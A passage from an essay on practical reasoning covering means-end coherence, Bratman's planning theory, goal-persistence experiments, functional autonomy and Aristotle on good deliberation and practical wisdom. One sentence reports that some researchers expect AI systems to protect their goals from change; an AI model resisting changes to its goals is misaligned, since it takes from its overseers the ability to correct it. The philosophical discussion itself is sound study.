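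Another suggestion was to replace fixed constraints with prices. An agent could run an imaginary market among its projects, charging each one for the space, materials and time it takes from the others. Those defending the post accepted this and said that strict constraints were only an illustration. Prices would deal with the renovation, since the head chef could close the kitchen if the benefit were greater than the cost to the other chefs. But the cost of a month without cooking depends on how much the meals matter, and in the restaurant that depends on its long-term success. If the agent has no final goal, its prices have to come from somewhere else, such as the goals of the people around it, and its designers would have to decide whose goals count and how much.

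Wentworth and Lorell did not claim to have worked out the constraints. They proposed dividing various optimisation problems into subproblems, writing down what each subproblem must leave undisturbed, and looking for recurring patterns. They also suggested training an AI system to work alongside copies of itself on shared goals, to see whether it learns to behave like the restaurant chef. Other writers on AI safety were still linking to the proposal in May 2026.

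## Holding to a subordinate end and letting it go

A subordinate end that interferes with nothing else is still no use if the agent never acts on it. Suppose the doctor tried the petition and the council ignored it. She still intends to get the well closed, and she now believes the council will act only if she surveys the water. But she does not intend to do a survey and never does one, though she has not changed her mind about the well or thought of another way to close it.

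In the *Groundwork* (4:417), Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that lie in his power, in so far as reason decides what he does. The last clause allows that someone not fully governed by reason may will an end without willing the means. Most modern philosophers have turned the principle into a requirement, though they disagree about what it requires and whether anyone has a reason to meet it.

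### What means-end coherence rules out

A person violates the requirement of means-end coherence if, at one and the same time, she

- intends an end,
- believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and
- does not intend that means.

Each part of this definition excludes cases in which nobody has made a mistake. She must intend the end, because wanting it is not enough. Jonathan Way, in an entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last night. This person cannot do both and so will neglect the means to at least one, which is not irrational. But someone who intends to finish the paper cannot rationally neglect the means to finishing it.

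She must also believe that the means is necessary. Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* gives the example of a charity that takes cheques by post and cash in a donation box. Either would be enough, so a donor who intends to post a cheque can ignore the box.

A person need not intend every necessary means to her end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who cannot pull a tooth without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she does. But she must intend to use her instruments, because otherwise she will not use them.

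Finally, she must believe that she has to form the intention now. A new doctoral student knows that she will eventually have to hand in final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Raz concluded that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. The doctor has such an opportunity if the council's last meeting of the year is three weeks away and the survey takes three weeks. If the meeting were next spring, she could coherently put off deciding about the survey. Brunero would also allow her a short time to adjust, since nobody can revise all their intentions the moment they learn something new.

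One case remains awkward because people can believe something without being certain of it. A man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he thinks there is a tiny chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think he can rationally go on intending to arrive on time. Others would say that arriving on time can still be his goal, but not his intention.

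### Intending the means or giving something up

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, but he does not intend to kill him. There are two ways of stating what rationality requires here:

- **Narrow scope:** if the ruler intends the end and has the belief, then rationality requires him to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires the ruler to be such that, if he intends the end and has the belief, he intends the means.

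On the narrow reading, the ruler can comply only by intending to kill his rival, given his ambition and his belief. On the wide reading, he can also comply by giving up power or by ceasing to believe that he needs to kill anyone.

If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that the ruler ought to intend a murder just because he has decided to stay in power. Philosophers call this result **bootstrapping**, and Darwall wanted to avoid it in the case of Jo and the cleaver. The wide reading implies only that the ruler ought to resolve the incoherence, which he can do by resigning. Broome defended the wide reading in 1999, and one of its main attractions is that it avoids bootstrapping.

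Critics such as Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny object that the wide reading makes all the ways of becoming coherent equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains why they seem unequal. If the doctor stops believing that the council wants a survey because she does not feel like doing one, she becomes coherent, but only through wishful thinking. If she gives up on the well, she seems to have escaped the requirement more than complied with it.

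Defenders of wide scope reply that rationality also includes separate rules about what one may base an attitude on. These rules forbid the doctor to drop her belief because it is inconvenient, but allow her to drop it because a councillor has told her that the petition will be enough after all. This reply seems right, because the wide requirement can identify a bad combination of attitudes without ranking the ways of ending it.

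Kieran Setiya, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan, raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the ruler is psychologically unable to give up his ambition or his belief. Then he can become coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and he ought to take the necessary means to whatever he ought to do, he ought to intend the murder after all. Michael Bratman answers that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that a man who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that matter. Brunero objects that the ruler may not know he has this inability, and that he might reflect carefully and choose the murder, which looks like self-government.

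Another way to avoid Setiya's result is to deny, as Darwall did, that incoherence implies anything about what a person has reason to do.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny concluded that there is no reason to be coherent that holds in every case. Coherence is a useful habit, but a useful habit need not be worth following every time. On his account, coherence seems to have authority because a person who notices that her attitudes clash comes to believe that she has conclusive reason to change one of them. From her point of view, being rational means doing something she already thinks she should do, though she may be wrong about what she should do.

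The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she resolves to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She has gone against her own judgement, but she has also corrected something, because her plan is now coherent. Kolodny's account has difficulty explaining what she has corrected.

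Kiesewetter explains incoherence through ordinary reasons, arguing that a person with incoherent attitudes must lack good reason for at least one of them. Ends that are merely permissible pose a problem for this view. Suppose you may go to the supermarket or not, and you would have to cycle there. Intending to go, believing that you have to cycle, and not intending to cycle are each fine on their own, and only the combination is irrational. Kiesewetter replies that keeping an intention you will not carry out tends to waste resources. The doctor wastes hers if she keeps her calendar clear for meetings about a well that will stay open because she has not surveyed it.

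Others look for something wrong with incoherence itself. Broome is sympathetic to the suggestion that the incoherence of attitudes is itself a reason to avoid having them together, but Kolodny finds it fetishistic to value coherence for its own sake. Alex Worsnip argues that coherence gives us reasons about how to deliberate. When the doctor considers what to do, she should rule out closing the well while not intending the survey, and choose among the other options. Brunero looks at what it would take for the attitudes to succeed. If the doctor doesn't intend the survey, either she is wrong that she needs to intend it or her intention to close the well will fail.

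Setiya and others trace the fault to her beliefs. They hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The doctor would then believe that she will get the well closed and that she will do so only if she intends a survey. Together, these beliefs would logically commit her to the false belief that she intends a survey. Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to ride on autopilot. He would still be incoherent if he thought that stopping there required him to intend to take a certain turning and he did not intend to take it.

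Brunero's explanation is probably the best of these for subordinate ends, because it shows why the doctor's attitudes cannot all fulfil their functions, and it also applies to the ruler. It does not show that the doctor ought to change her attitudes. She needs ordinary reasons for that, such as the fever in the town and the time she is wasting. The ruler's ordinary reasons favour resigning.

### Action instead of intention

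Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), rejects the starting point of this debate. In his theory, instrumental rationality is a relation between intentional actions, such as baking a cake and whipping the eggs for it. He also extends it beyond necessary means, holding that an agent is irrational if she is pursuing an end and knowingly fails to pursue some means that would be sufficient for it.

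Brunero thinks the focus on action leaves out cases in which nobody has acted yet. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow, believes he must register online before registration closes tonight, and does not intend to register. He has not packed his bag or looked up the route, so he is not yet pursuing anything, but he is already irrational. Tenenbaum could reply that actions have gaps. Someone who stops to check on the cat while baking a cake is still baking it, and the swimmer's action might simply start with a gap. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never does anything towards the race, there is no action for the gap to belong to.

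He also gives a counterexample to the claim about sufficient means. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it and lobbies committee members instead, though she isn't sure this will succeed. She knowingly passes over the only sufficient means she has, yet she seems perfectly rational.

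Tenenbaum handles such cases by saying that Patty's end is now *trying* to get a hire, for which lobbying is sufficient. Brunero doubts this, because Patty would say that she wants to hire a logician, not just to try. In a second version, the mathematics department has offered Patty one of its posts, and she need only collect the paperwork from the mathematics building. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she lobbies the committee instead. If unwillingness is enough to turn her end into trying, the second Patty is as rational as the first. Brunero thinks she plainly isn't, because only the first Patty has a good reason to refuse.

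This matters for most subordinate ends, because agents usually have several possible means, none of them necessary. The doctor can give up a sure way of closing the well and remain rational. Whether she does depends on why she gave it up, not just on whether her intentions and beliefs are coherent.

### Plans as a way of saving thought

Even a coherent agent would get little done if she decided afresh each morning what to do. A survey takes three weeks, and the doctor must still be working on it in the third. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as parts of larger, usually incomplete plans. The doctor can decide in April to survey the water in May and leave open which streams to test on which days.

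On Bratman's theory, intentions differ from desires in three ways. First, an intention poses problems, since an agent who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it. Once the doctor intends to do the survey, she has to find sample bottles and somebody to see her patients. Second, an intention filters out incompatible options. The doctor may want both to do the survey and to visit her sister two hundred miles away in May, but once she intends to do the survey, she cannot also intend to make the visit, so she does not have to weigh it up. Third, an intention resists reconsideration. The doctor settled the matter in April, so on an ordinary morning in May she collects water without deciding again whether to do the survey.

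Holding to a subordinate end saves a lot of thought. If the doctor spent an hour every morning comparing the survey with everything else she might do, she would lose 21 hours over the three weeks. She could make up that loss only if she found something much better to do. A settled plan also lets other people rely on her. Her brother can agree to carry the samples to the city because he knows she will have them ready.

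The habits that save thought can also keep her working on a bad plan. Suppose that in the second week she hears that a chemist tested the same well last year. If she does not reconsider her plan, she may spend two more weeks producing results that already exist. Bratman accepted that this can happen to a rational person. He judged habits of reconsideration by how well they serve an agent over time, so following a good habit can be reasonable even on an occasion when it turns out badly.

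In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman limited this defence to cases in which the agent carries on without deliberating. If the doctor stops to think and sees that another week of sampling is pointless, she cannot justify continuing by saying that sticking to plans is generally useful, because that would be worshipping a rule. He conjectured that the designers of a planning program might do better without this limit.

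In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for such a program. Programs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention programs because they store separately what they treat as true (beliefs), the outcomes they favour (desires) and the plans they have adopted (intentions). One part of the 1988 design looks for ways to fill in existing plans, and another looks for opportunities that arise when the world changes. Both send their suggestions through a filter, which discards any that are incompatible with current plans. A final part weighs the remaining options.

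With only the filter, the program could never change course. Bratman and colleagues therefore added an override that lets through incompatible options if they meet certain conditions. A nurse would work this way if she ignored every interruption to her rounds except a patient who had stopped breathing. The designer can make the program *cautious*, so that many things trigger the override, or *bold*, so that few do. The check has to be quick, because deliberating at length about whether to deliberate would save no time.

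How often a program should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its world changes. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested programs of this type on a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared. The boldest programs finished each plan before reconsidering, and the most cautious reconsidered after every step. The bold programs did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent so much time reconsidering plans that were still good. But on a fast-changing grid the bold programs kept heading for targets that had gone, and the cautious ones did better.

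A designer still has to decide what should trigger reconsideration. One recent proposal is to reopen a decision whenever an incompatible option looks valuable enough, judging by some feature the agent can check with almost no effort. The doctor could then ignore most news in May but take notice if someone mentioned existing test results. An agent following this rule would miss options whose value is hard to see at a glance.

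### How people hold on to goals

Experiments suggest that people hold to a goal longer than they should, at least in laboratory games. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues asked 30 people to fill fishing nets on a screen. On each turn, participants saw how much octopus, crab and fish was available and chose one kind to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost everything already in it, and only a full net earned a reward. The amounts drifted from turn to turn, and each had a one-in-ten chance of a sudden large change.

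Switching can save time even when the current subordinate end is more than half complete. Suppose a net holds 100 units and you have 60 units of fish. At 10 fish a turn, you need four more turns to fill it. If you can catch 40 crab a turn and both rates stay the same, you could empty the net and fill it with crab in three. As with the half-finished petition, the fish already in the net matter only because they reduce the number of turns needed to finish filling it with fish.

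Real offers changed, so Holton and colleagues compared people with a model that simulated many possible future offers and chose whatever would fill the net soonest on average. Participants stuck with their current catch more than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. They also became less sensitive to both reasons for switching, a better alternative ("temptation") and a collapse in their own catch ("frustration"), but the effect of temptation faded faster. If the doctor is like them, late in the survey she would be more likely to notice that her bottles were leaking than that somebody was offering a better test.

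Attention may be part of the explanation. In a second session, three symbols for the catches flashed between choices, and participants had to click where each had appeared. They were faster and more accurate with the symbol for the catch they were pursuing, although the clicking had no effect on later offers. Participants with a bigger difference in accuracy also tended to be more reluctant to switch, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Holton and colleagues then gave the fishing task to 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, stuck to their goals less and did better in the game.

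Sunk cost, the tendency to let past investment influence a decision when it no longer matters, is a common but incomplete explanation for such persistence. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice once they learned the requirements, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

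The three argue that this stubbornness often helps people outside the laboratory. Someone who decides in the morning to make a lasagne can ignore recipes for anything else and is less likely to be tempted by a takeaway on the way home. She can also ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. The fishing game offers few of these benefits, so a habit that lowers scores there could still be useful in ordinary life. This is plausible, but the experiments measured how much people persist and didn't test whether persisting helps them elsewhere.

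Holton and colleagues also suggest how a person could stay committed to a goal without getting stuck. She could keep checking the goal against a stored standard, such as the progress she would normally expect, and look at alternatives only when it falls short. Biologists have found that a similar rule gives a good description of when foraging animals leave a patch of food. The rule would let the doctor drop a failing survey without comparing it with every alternative each day. But it would not alert her if the survey had become pointless while still going smoothly.

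### When a means becomes an end

A person may also hold on to a subordinate end because it no longer feels subordinate. Holton and colleagues borrow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's example of people who take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win once the game is under way. Trying to win helps a player decide what to do from one moment to the next, while trying to be healthy helps very little with that. But he may keep trying to win with a bad knee, when doing so benefits neither his health nor his friends.

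The wish to win usually ends with the match, but some subordinate ends last longer. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money only for what it will buy, but many come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it can grow even as they lose interest in spending it. Mill thought money, like music or health, could become part of a person's happiness, so he did not treat this change as a mistake in reasoning. He explained the love of virtue in the same way. But he objected that the love of money often makes people harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue makes them a blessing to those around them.

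In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport called the general phenomenon **functional autonomy**. He held that an adult's motives can grow out of earlier needs and then continue without them, so we cannot tell what keeps a motive going now just from knowing how it began. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he has retired with plenty of money. A craftsman may go on doing careful work even when his income no longer depends on it.

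His idea describes the change better than it explains it, since many people work for pay for forty years and never come to love the job. Some recent writing on AI offers a partial explanation by comparing strategies with genes. The genes that plants use to make chlorophyll hardly ever change, because so many later genes depend on them. An observer who noticed only that they persist might think that everything else in the plant exists to pass them on. Similarly, a person who adopts a strategy early and builds others on it finds it hard to give up.

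The doctor's clinic could become fixed like this. Her nurses have trained for it, her brother's business relies on repairing it, and most of her friends work there. If closing the well cured so many people that the town no longer needed a clinic, she would still find it very hard to close hers. If the gene comparison holds, what matters is how many of her other ends depend on the clinic, and it would be a mistake to ask whether it is "really" a final end or a means.

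Critics of the gene comparison think the old distinction is still useful. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop if she learns that it isn't, but someone who likes the taste will keep eating it. People also love some things the first time they try them, before any of their other plans could depend on them. Another objection is that subordinate ends are like employees who gradually take over a company. The founders would prevent the takeover if they could do so without giving anything up, and some researchers expect AI systems to protect their goals from change for a similar reason. The gene comparison may therefore show how ends change without showing that anyone should welcome the change.

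The chlorophyll case helps separate two reasons for keeping the clinic. The doctor may keep it because closing it would damage other things she cares about. The clinic is then still a means to those things, and she should compare that damage with the cost of staying open. Or she may have come to care about the clinic itself. She then has a new end, and she is making a mistake only if she tells herself and her donors that the town still needs the clinic.

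### Ends adopted for the sake of having them

People can sometimes sensibly acquire an end for the sake of something else and then pursue it for itself. David Schmidtz argued in *Choosing Ends* (1994) that this is how people can rationally choose final ends. A student, for example, may want to settle on a career she can devote herself to. Schmidtz calls this goal a **maieutic** end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends.

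Suppose she chooses medicine. She *adopted* this end because she needed something to devote herself to. But if she kept treating medicine only as a way of having a career, she would not have what she wanted, which was work she cared about. She achieves the maieutic end only if she comes to pursue medicine for its own sake. An ordinary means does not require this, since a ticket gets you to Alaska whether or not you care about the ticket itself.

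Harry Frankfurt made a related argument in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). We usually think that means get their value from ends, but ends are also useful to us because they give us something to do. A person with no final ends would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and her life would be empty. Useful work is itself one of the things that make life worth living, and work can't be useful without an end to serve. So when we choose an end, we should consider the activity it would require as well as the value of achieving it.

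Frankfurt's argument gives us reason to have some final ends, but not to keep whichever ones we happen to have. A miser's hoard also gives him something to live for, though it requires little beyond saving and counting. The doctor's work uses her skill and her knowledge of her neighbours, and it changes as they do. If the town no longer needs the clinic, she has reason to look for equally demanding work, but her need for such work is no reason to keep the clinic open.

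## Aristotle on good deliberation, cleverness and practical wisdom

The doctor can now find subordinate ends, choose among them, keep them from interfering with one another and drop them when they stop serving the town. A swindler could learn to do all of this too. In Book VI, chapter 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what excellence in deliberation (*euboulia*) is and whether someone with a bad end can have it. His answer leads him to compare mere cleverness with practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of reasoning truly about how to act in order to live well.

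### What good deliberation is not

Aristotle identifies good deliberation by elimination. He rules out knowledge because deliberation is a kind of inquiry, and nobody inquires into what he already knows. Once the doctor knows that the well is causing the fever, she stops looking for the cause and deliberates only about what she has not yet settled, such as how to get the well closed.

Aristotle also distinguishes good deliberation from good guessing, because guessing is quick and involves no reasoning, while deliberation takes a long time. He cites a saying that we should deliberate slowly and then act quickly on our conclusion. He excludes quick wit too, which he considers a sort of good guessing. A nurse who correctly diagnoses a child at a glance has not deliberated, though her gift may be valuable.

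Aristotle argues that good deliberation must be some kind of correctness, because a person who deliberates badly makes a mistake and a person who deliberates well does not. It cannot be correctness of knowledge, because knowledge is never mistaken and so has no correct and incorrect kinds. It is also not the same as having the right opinion about what to do, because correctness of opinion is just truth, and whatever a person has an opinion about is already determined.

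Pires de Oliveira (2017), in *Nicomachean Ethics VI.9*, explains that someone who deliberates treats the matter as still open. Sarah Broadie takes Aristotle to mean that it really is open, not just unknown to the deliberator. An opinion is also an assertion. The doctor asserts something if she says that the council will listen to a survey, but not while she is still asking whether to do one. Good deliberation must therefore be correctness of *thinking*, by which Aristotle means the search that comes before any assertion.

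### The goal, the manner and the time

This is still too broad, because thinking can be correct in several ways. Aristotle adds three conditions and illustrates each with someone who fails it.

The condition on the goal excludes bad people and weak-willed people, who act against their own better judgement. Suppose a man who has sworn off drink correctly works out which neighbour keeps brandy and what excuse will get him through the door. He gets what he was after, but Aristotle says that such a person will have got himself a great evil, whereas people think of having deliberated well as a good thing. Good deliberation is therefore the kind that, in the online translation *Book 6*, "tends to attain what is good". The word "tends" suggests that the doctor could deliberate well about the clinic even if the brewer who promised to pay for it went bankrupt the next day.

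The condition on the manner is harder to interpret. Aristotle says that a person can arrive at what he ought to do through a syllogism with a false middle term, and that this is not good deliberation. The Greek phrase *di' hou* ("through which") could refer to the means the person uses or to the reason he relies on. Suppose the doctor ought to get the well closed. If she does it by forging the survey, she has used the wrong means. If she tests the water honestly but wants the well closed because she thinks its smell causes the fever, she has the wrong reason.

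Terence Irwin takes the passage to be about reasons. René Antoine Gauthier and Jean Yves Jolif take it to be about means, and conclude that Aristotle here denies that the end justifies the means. Pires de Oliveira agrees with them about the passage. He points out that Aristotle always describes deliberation as a way of finding what to do, never of justifying it, so a remark about justification would be out of place here.

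However, forging a survey can be wrong even if nothing in the forger's reasoning is false, and Aristotle does mention a false middle term. Pires de Oliveira thinks that Aristotle uses the vocabulary of syllogisms only loosely in the *Ethics*, which weakens this objection but does not remove it. Broadie leaves the question open, which seems wise. On either reading, a good result does not show that somebody deliberated well.

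The condition on **time** excludes a person who takes a long time to reach an answer that someone else reaches quickly. Aristotle seems to contradict himself here, since he has just said that people deliberate for a long time. Pires de Oliveira, like several earlier commentators, resolves this by reading him as excluding only deliberation that ends too late to be useful. If the council votes on Friday, the doctor may spend all of Thursday deciding whether to speak, as long as she decides before the vote.

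### One end or a whole life

Aristotle then says that a person can deliberate well either towards a particular end or "without qualification", which means towards the unqualified end. He does not explain the difference. Most scholars compare it with chapter 5 of the same book, where Aristotle contrasts deliberating about health or strength with deliberating about the good life in general. On this reading, the unqualified end is happiness. For example, a doctor who organises the town's health brilliantly, but loses her friends and never sees her children, has deliberated well towards a particular end but badly about her life as a whole.

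Thomas Tuozzo takes deliberation about a particular end, such as health or strength, to be technical reasoning, because these are the ends of the crafts of medicine and gymnastics. He takes unqualified deliberation to be moral reasoning. Pires de Oliveira replies that people deliberate about health without practising medicine. A patient decides whether to follow a prescription, for example, and Aristotle mentions someone who chooses light meat because it is healthy.

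Lucas Angioni proposed a more surprising reading, on which "without qualification" means "with no further specification". Unqualified good deliberation would then be skill in reaching any end, good or bad. Pires de Oliveira objects that Aristotle has just made a good goal part of the definition and is unlikely to drop it a few lines later. The objection seems right, since Angioni's reading would count the man with the brandy as a good deliberator after all.

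Pires de Oliveira himself holds that someone who deliberates well without qualification does so in every area of life, not just one. He adds that practical wisdom requires good deliberation, but a person can deliberate well without being practically wise. The man with the brandy, for example, might deliberate very well about his daughter's schooling.

### The disputed last sentence

The chapter ends with a sentence (1142b31–33) that scholars have disputed for more than a century. Aristotle says that if practically wise people deliberate well, then good deliberation is correctness about "what conduces to the goal of which prudence is the true apprehension", where "prudence" translates *phronesis*.

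The English is ambiguous in the same way as the Greek. Practical wisdom could be a true grasp of *the goal* or of *what conduces to the goal*. The Greek pronoun for "of which" is singular and fits a neuter noun, but "end" (*telos*) and "what is expedient" (*sympheron*) are both neuter singular, so the pronoun could refer to either. *Telos* is the more natural choice because it stands right next to the pronoun, but a pronoun can also refer to a whole phrase.

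If practical wisdom grasps the goal, then people can understand through reason, at least in part, what they should live for. Anthony Kenny, Nancy Sherman, and Gauthier and Jolif went further and took the sentence as evidence that practical wisdom *supplies* the goal. If practical wisdom grasps only what conduces to the goal, as John Burnet and Pierre Aubenque thought, then Aristotle is repeating his remark in Book III that we deliberate about means, and something other than practical wisdom must supply the goal.

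The grammar settles less than either side has hoped, because someone can grasp an end without having supplied it. A ship's navigator, for example, has to know the destination even though the owner chose it. C. D. C. Reeve reads the sentence this way, holding that practical wisdom grasps the truth about ends but that natural or habituated virtue enables it to do so. Pires de Oliveira also leans towards this reading, but thinks the other has merit too.

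Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, starts from the opposite reading of the grammar but ends up close to Reeve. He takes practical wisdom to be a true conception of what conduces to the end, but adds that it must be aware of the end to choose the means. Some other faculty must therefore provide the correct conception of the end. Both readings leave open which faculty that is.

### Cleverness

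In chapter 12, Aristotle asks what use practical wisdom is. A good person seems to do good things already, and anyone else could ask a wise friend for advice, just as patients take a doctor's advice without learning medicine. He replies in part that virtue of character makes the goal right, and practical wisdom makes the things towards it right (1144a7–9).

Aristotle then introduces cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to do what leads to a chosen target and to hit it. Greek speakers commonly used the word for people who got their way by deceit, but he uses it neutrally. He says that cleverness is praiseworthy if the target is noble and unscrupulousness if the target is bad.

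Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Suppose a kind widow wants to help the sick and gives her money to one quack after another. Her goal is good, but she keeps failing to achieve it, so Aristotle would not call her practically wise.

A clever person cannot become practically wise just by getting cleverer. Aristotle calls cleverness an eye of the soul, and says it does not acquire practical wisdom without virtue. Practical reasoning starts from a premise of the form "since the end, or what is best, is such-and-such", and only a good person sees what is really best. Vice corrupts people and makes them mistaken about the starting points of action.

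Aristotle had already described this kind of damage in chapter 5. Pleasure and pain corrupt beliefs about what to do, though not every belief. A man ruined by drink can still see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he loses sight of what he should be acting for. Aristotle says this is why temperance preserves practical wisdom.

### How virtue and practical wisdom depend on each other

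The argument so far is that practical wisdom needs virtue. In chapter 13 Aristotle argues that virtue also needs practical wisdom. Some people are brave or generous by nature, even as children, but without understanding these natural virtues can do harm, much as a strong man who cannot see falls heavily when he moves. The widow's generosity is of this sort, and having more money to give would lead her to support more quacks.

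For Aristotle, natural virtue becomes virtue in the full sense when a person also has practical wisdom. He concludes that no one can be good in the full sense without practical wisdom, or practically wise without virtue of character.

Although full virtue and practical wisdom each require the other, the widow doesn't need to have one before she can start acquiring the other. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a paper in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, treats full virtue as the perfection of natural virtue, and practical wisdom as the perfection of what would otherwise be mere cleverness. People can have natural virtue and some cleverness from the beginning and improve both together. After her third quack, the widow might start asking what her gifts actually do for the sick, and so become both a better judge and more truly generous.

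### Character as the source of the end

Jessica Moss's *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) takes its title from a remark of Aristotle's, which she reads literally. She understands this virtue as a state of the non-rational part of the soul. As Hämäläinen describes her view, people who repeatedly do good things come to enjoy them. Their imagination, which is not a rational faculty, then presents such actions as pleasant. Reason applies the label "good" to what imagination presents, so that people can use it in deliberation.

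If the doctor carried soup to sick neighbours as a girl and came to like it, this would explain how caring for the sick became her end. She would have acquired that end through her character, without having to argue herself into it, and then reasoned about means such as wells and clinics.

The passage that best supports this view is in Book VII, chapter 8 (1151a15–19), where Aristotle compares the ends of action to the starting points of mathematics. He says reasoning does not teach us the starting points in either case. In action, virtue teaches them, whether it is natural or comes from habit. Pires de Oliveira cites this passage to show that Aristotle thinks character, not practical wisdom, sets our ends.

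The hardest passage for Moss is Book VI, chapter 13, where Aristotle says that virtue *involves* right reason rather than merely agreeing with it (1144b26–27). If full virtue is partly a state of reason, then "virtue makes the goal right" does not show that the goal comes from something non-rational. A defender of Moss could answer that virtue involves reason only because it needs reason to work out the means.

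The life of contemplation is also a problem for the view that character, rather than intellect, supplies our ends. A child can carry soup before she understands why it is good, but nobody can practise contemplating before understanding something. Moss accepts that the intellect may supply the highest end of people who live for contemplation, though she thinks it does this by drawing on what their characters already present as good.

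### Reason as the source of the end

On the rival view, reason must at least help to discover which ends are good. This view goes back to Aspasius, who wrote the earliest known commentary on the *Ethics* in the second century, and many modern scholars hold some version of it. Irwin, like Wiggins, thinks deliberation makes the end more definite. John Cooper thinks this happens through dialectic, in which people test common opinions about the good life against one another. John McDowell doubts that intellect and character make separate contributions, since a good upbringing forms both at once.

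Hämäläinen defends the rationalist view against Moss. He relies on chapter 13 of Book VI and chapter 13 of Book I, where Aristotle says that reason urges people towards what is best and that the desiring part of the soul can listen to reason or fight it. If desire can fight reason over what to pursue, reason must have its own view of what is worth pursuing. His best evidence is the passage saying that virtue involves right reason, because habit alone could produce actions that merely agree with right reason.

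The hardest passage for rationalists is in Book VII, where Aristotle says that reasoning does not teach the starting points of action. They can reply that people first learn from habit *that* something is good and later learn from reason *why* it is. Aspasius already thought that even virtuous people learn from reason both what they must do and what justifies it. On the rationalists' reading, the doctor would have acquired her end in childhood and come to understand it through later thinking.

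In *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, de Sousa (2024) makes a related proposal that people who are not fully virtuous can still aim at fine ends, and that full virtue also enables them to aim at those ends *for their own sakes*. The man who has sworn off drink can therefore have the right end when he resolves to stay sober, even though he doesn't pursue it as a fully virtuous person would. This account has the advantage of explaining how weak-willed people can go against a perfectly good resolution.

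A combined account seems to fit these passages best. Aristotle denies that reasoning *teaches* people their ends in the first place, but he never says that people cannot use reason to make an end more definite or to understand what is good about it. The two sides would still disagree about whether someone with a bad upbringing could reason his way to a good end.

### Reason in carrying out a decision

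*Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that both sides of this debate overlook part of what practical wisdom does. They discuss how reason affects what people want and decide, but Aristotle also thought that reason is at work in the action itself.

In the paper's main example, a woman's brother and his wife have both lost their jobs. Their debts are growing, and her brother is too proud to ask for help. After weeks of thought, she decides to offer him money. She hasn't decided what words to use or whether to raise the subject at once, and she could not sensibly do so in advance because these choices depend on how he reacts. While talking to him at home, she realises that he would be more likely to accept over lunch, so she takes him out.

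This explains why asking a wise friend for advice is not enough. The advice "Offer him money" is not much use to someone who would offer it clumsily. But the paper does not base its argument on tact, because surgeons also need skill to carry out a decision, and a clumsy person might be lucky every time. Its main point is that the agent must grasp what makes the action good. Someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish speaker is not speaking Spanish, because the sounds express no knowledge of the language. Similarly, a person who follows wise advice without seeing what is good about it does the right things but does not act virtuously. Medicine is different, since a pill works just as well for a patient who does not know why he is taking it.

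The best passage for this view is at the end of Book VI (1145a5–6), where Aristotle says that practical wisdom makes us *do* the things towards the end. He also defines cleverness as a power to do things, not just to think of them. The evidence against this view is that he says in chapter 7 that the work of the practically wise person is above all to deliberate well, and in chapter 9 he discusses only deliberation.

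The hardest passage to explain is probably 1152a10 in Book VII, where Aristotle says that a clever person can be weak-willed. If cleverness is skill in carrying things out, it is puzzling that a clever person could fail to carry out his own decision. The paper's answer is that he may give up the decision too easily, or may use his skill to get what he craves instead. The man with the brandy does both. This answer works, but it means that being good at carrying out decisions does not include sticking to them.

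According to the paper, virtue and reason together determine what a good person aims at in a particular situation. The sister's generosity inclines her to help, but she has to understand her brother to know what would count as helping him.

### A skilled fraudster

Suppose a stranger arrives in the doctor's town and raises money for a children's ward he will never build. He finds out who gives to charity and why, pays a retired nurse to vouch for him, and plans to leave the morning before the council inspects his accounts. Everything goes as he intended.

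| What good deliberation requires | The fraudster |
|---|---|
| Searching and reasoning, not guessing | Meets it |
| Finding steps that lead to the target | Meets it |
| Finishing in time to act | Meets it |
| Getting there through the right middle step | Fails it if this means using decent means, but may meet it if this means reasoning from true premises |
| Aiming at something good | Fails it |
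| Succeeding with respect to life as a whole | Fails it |

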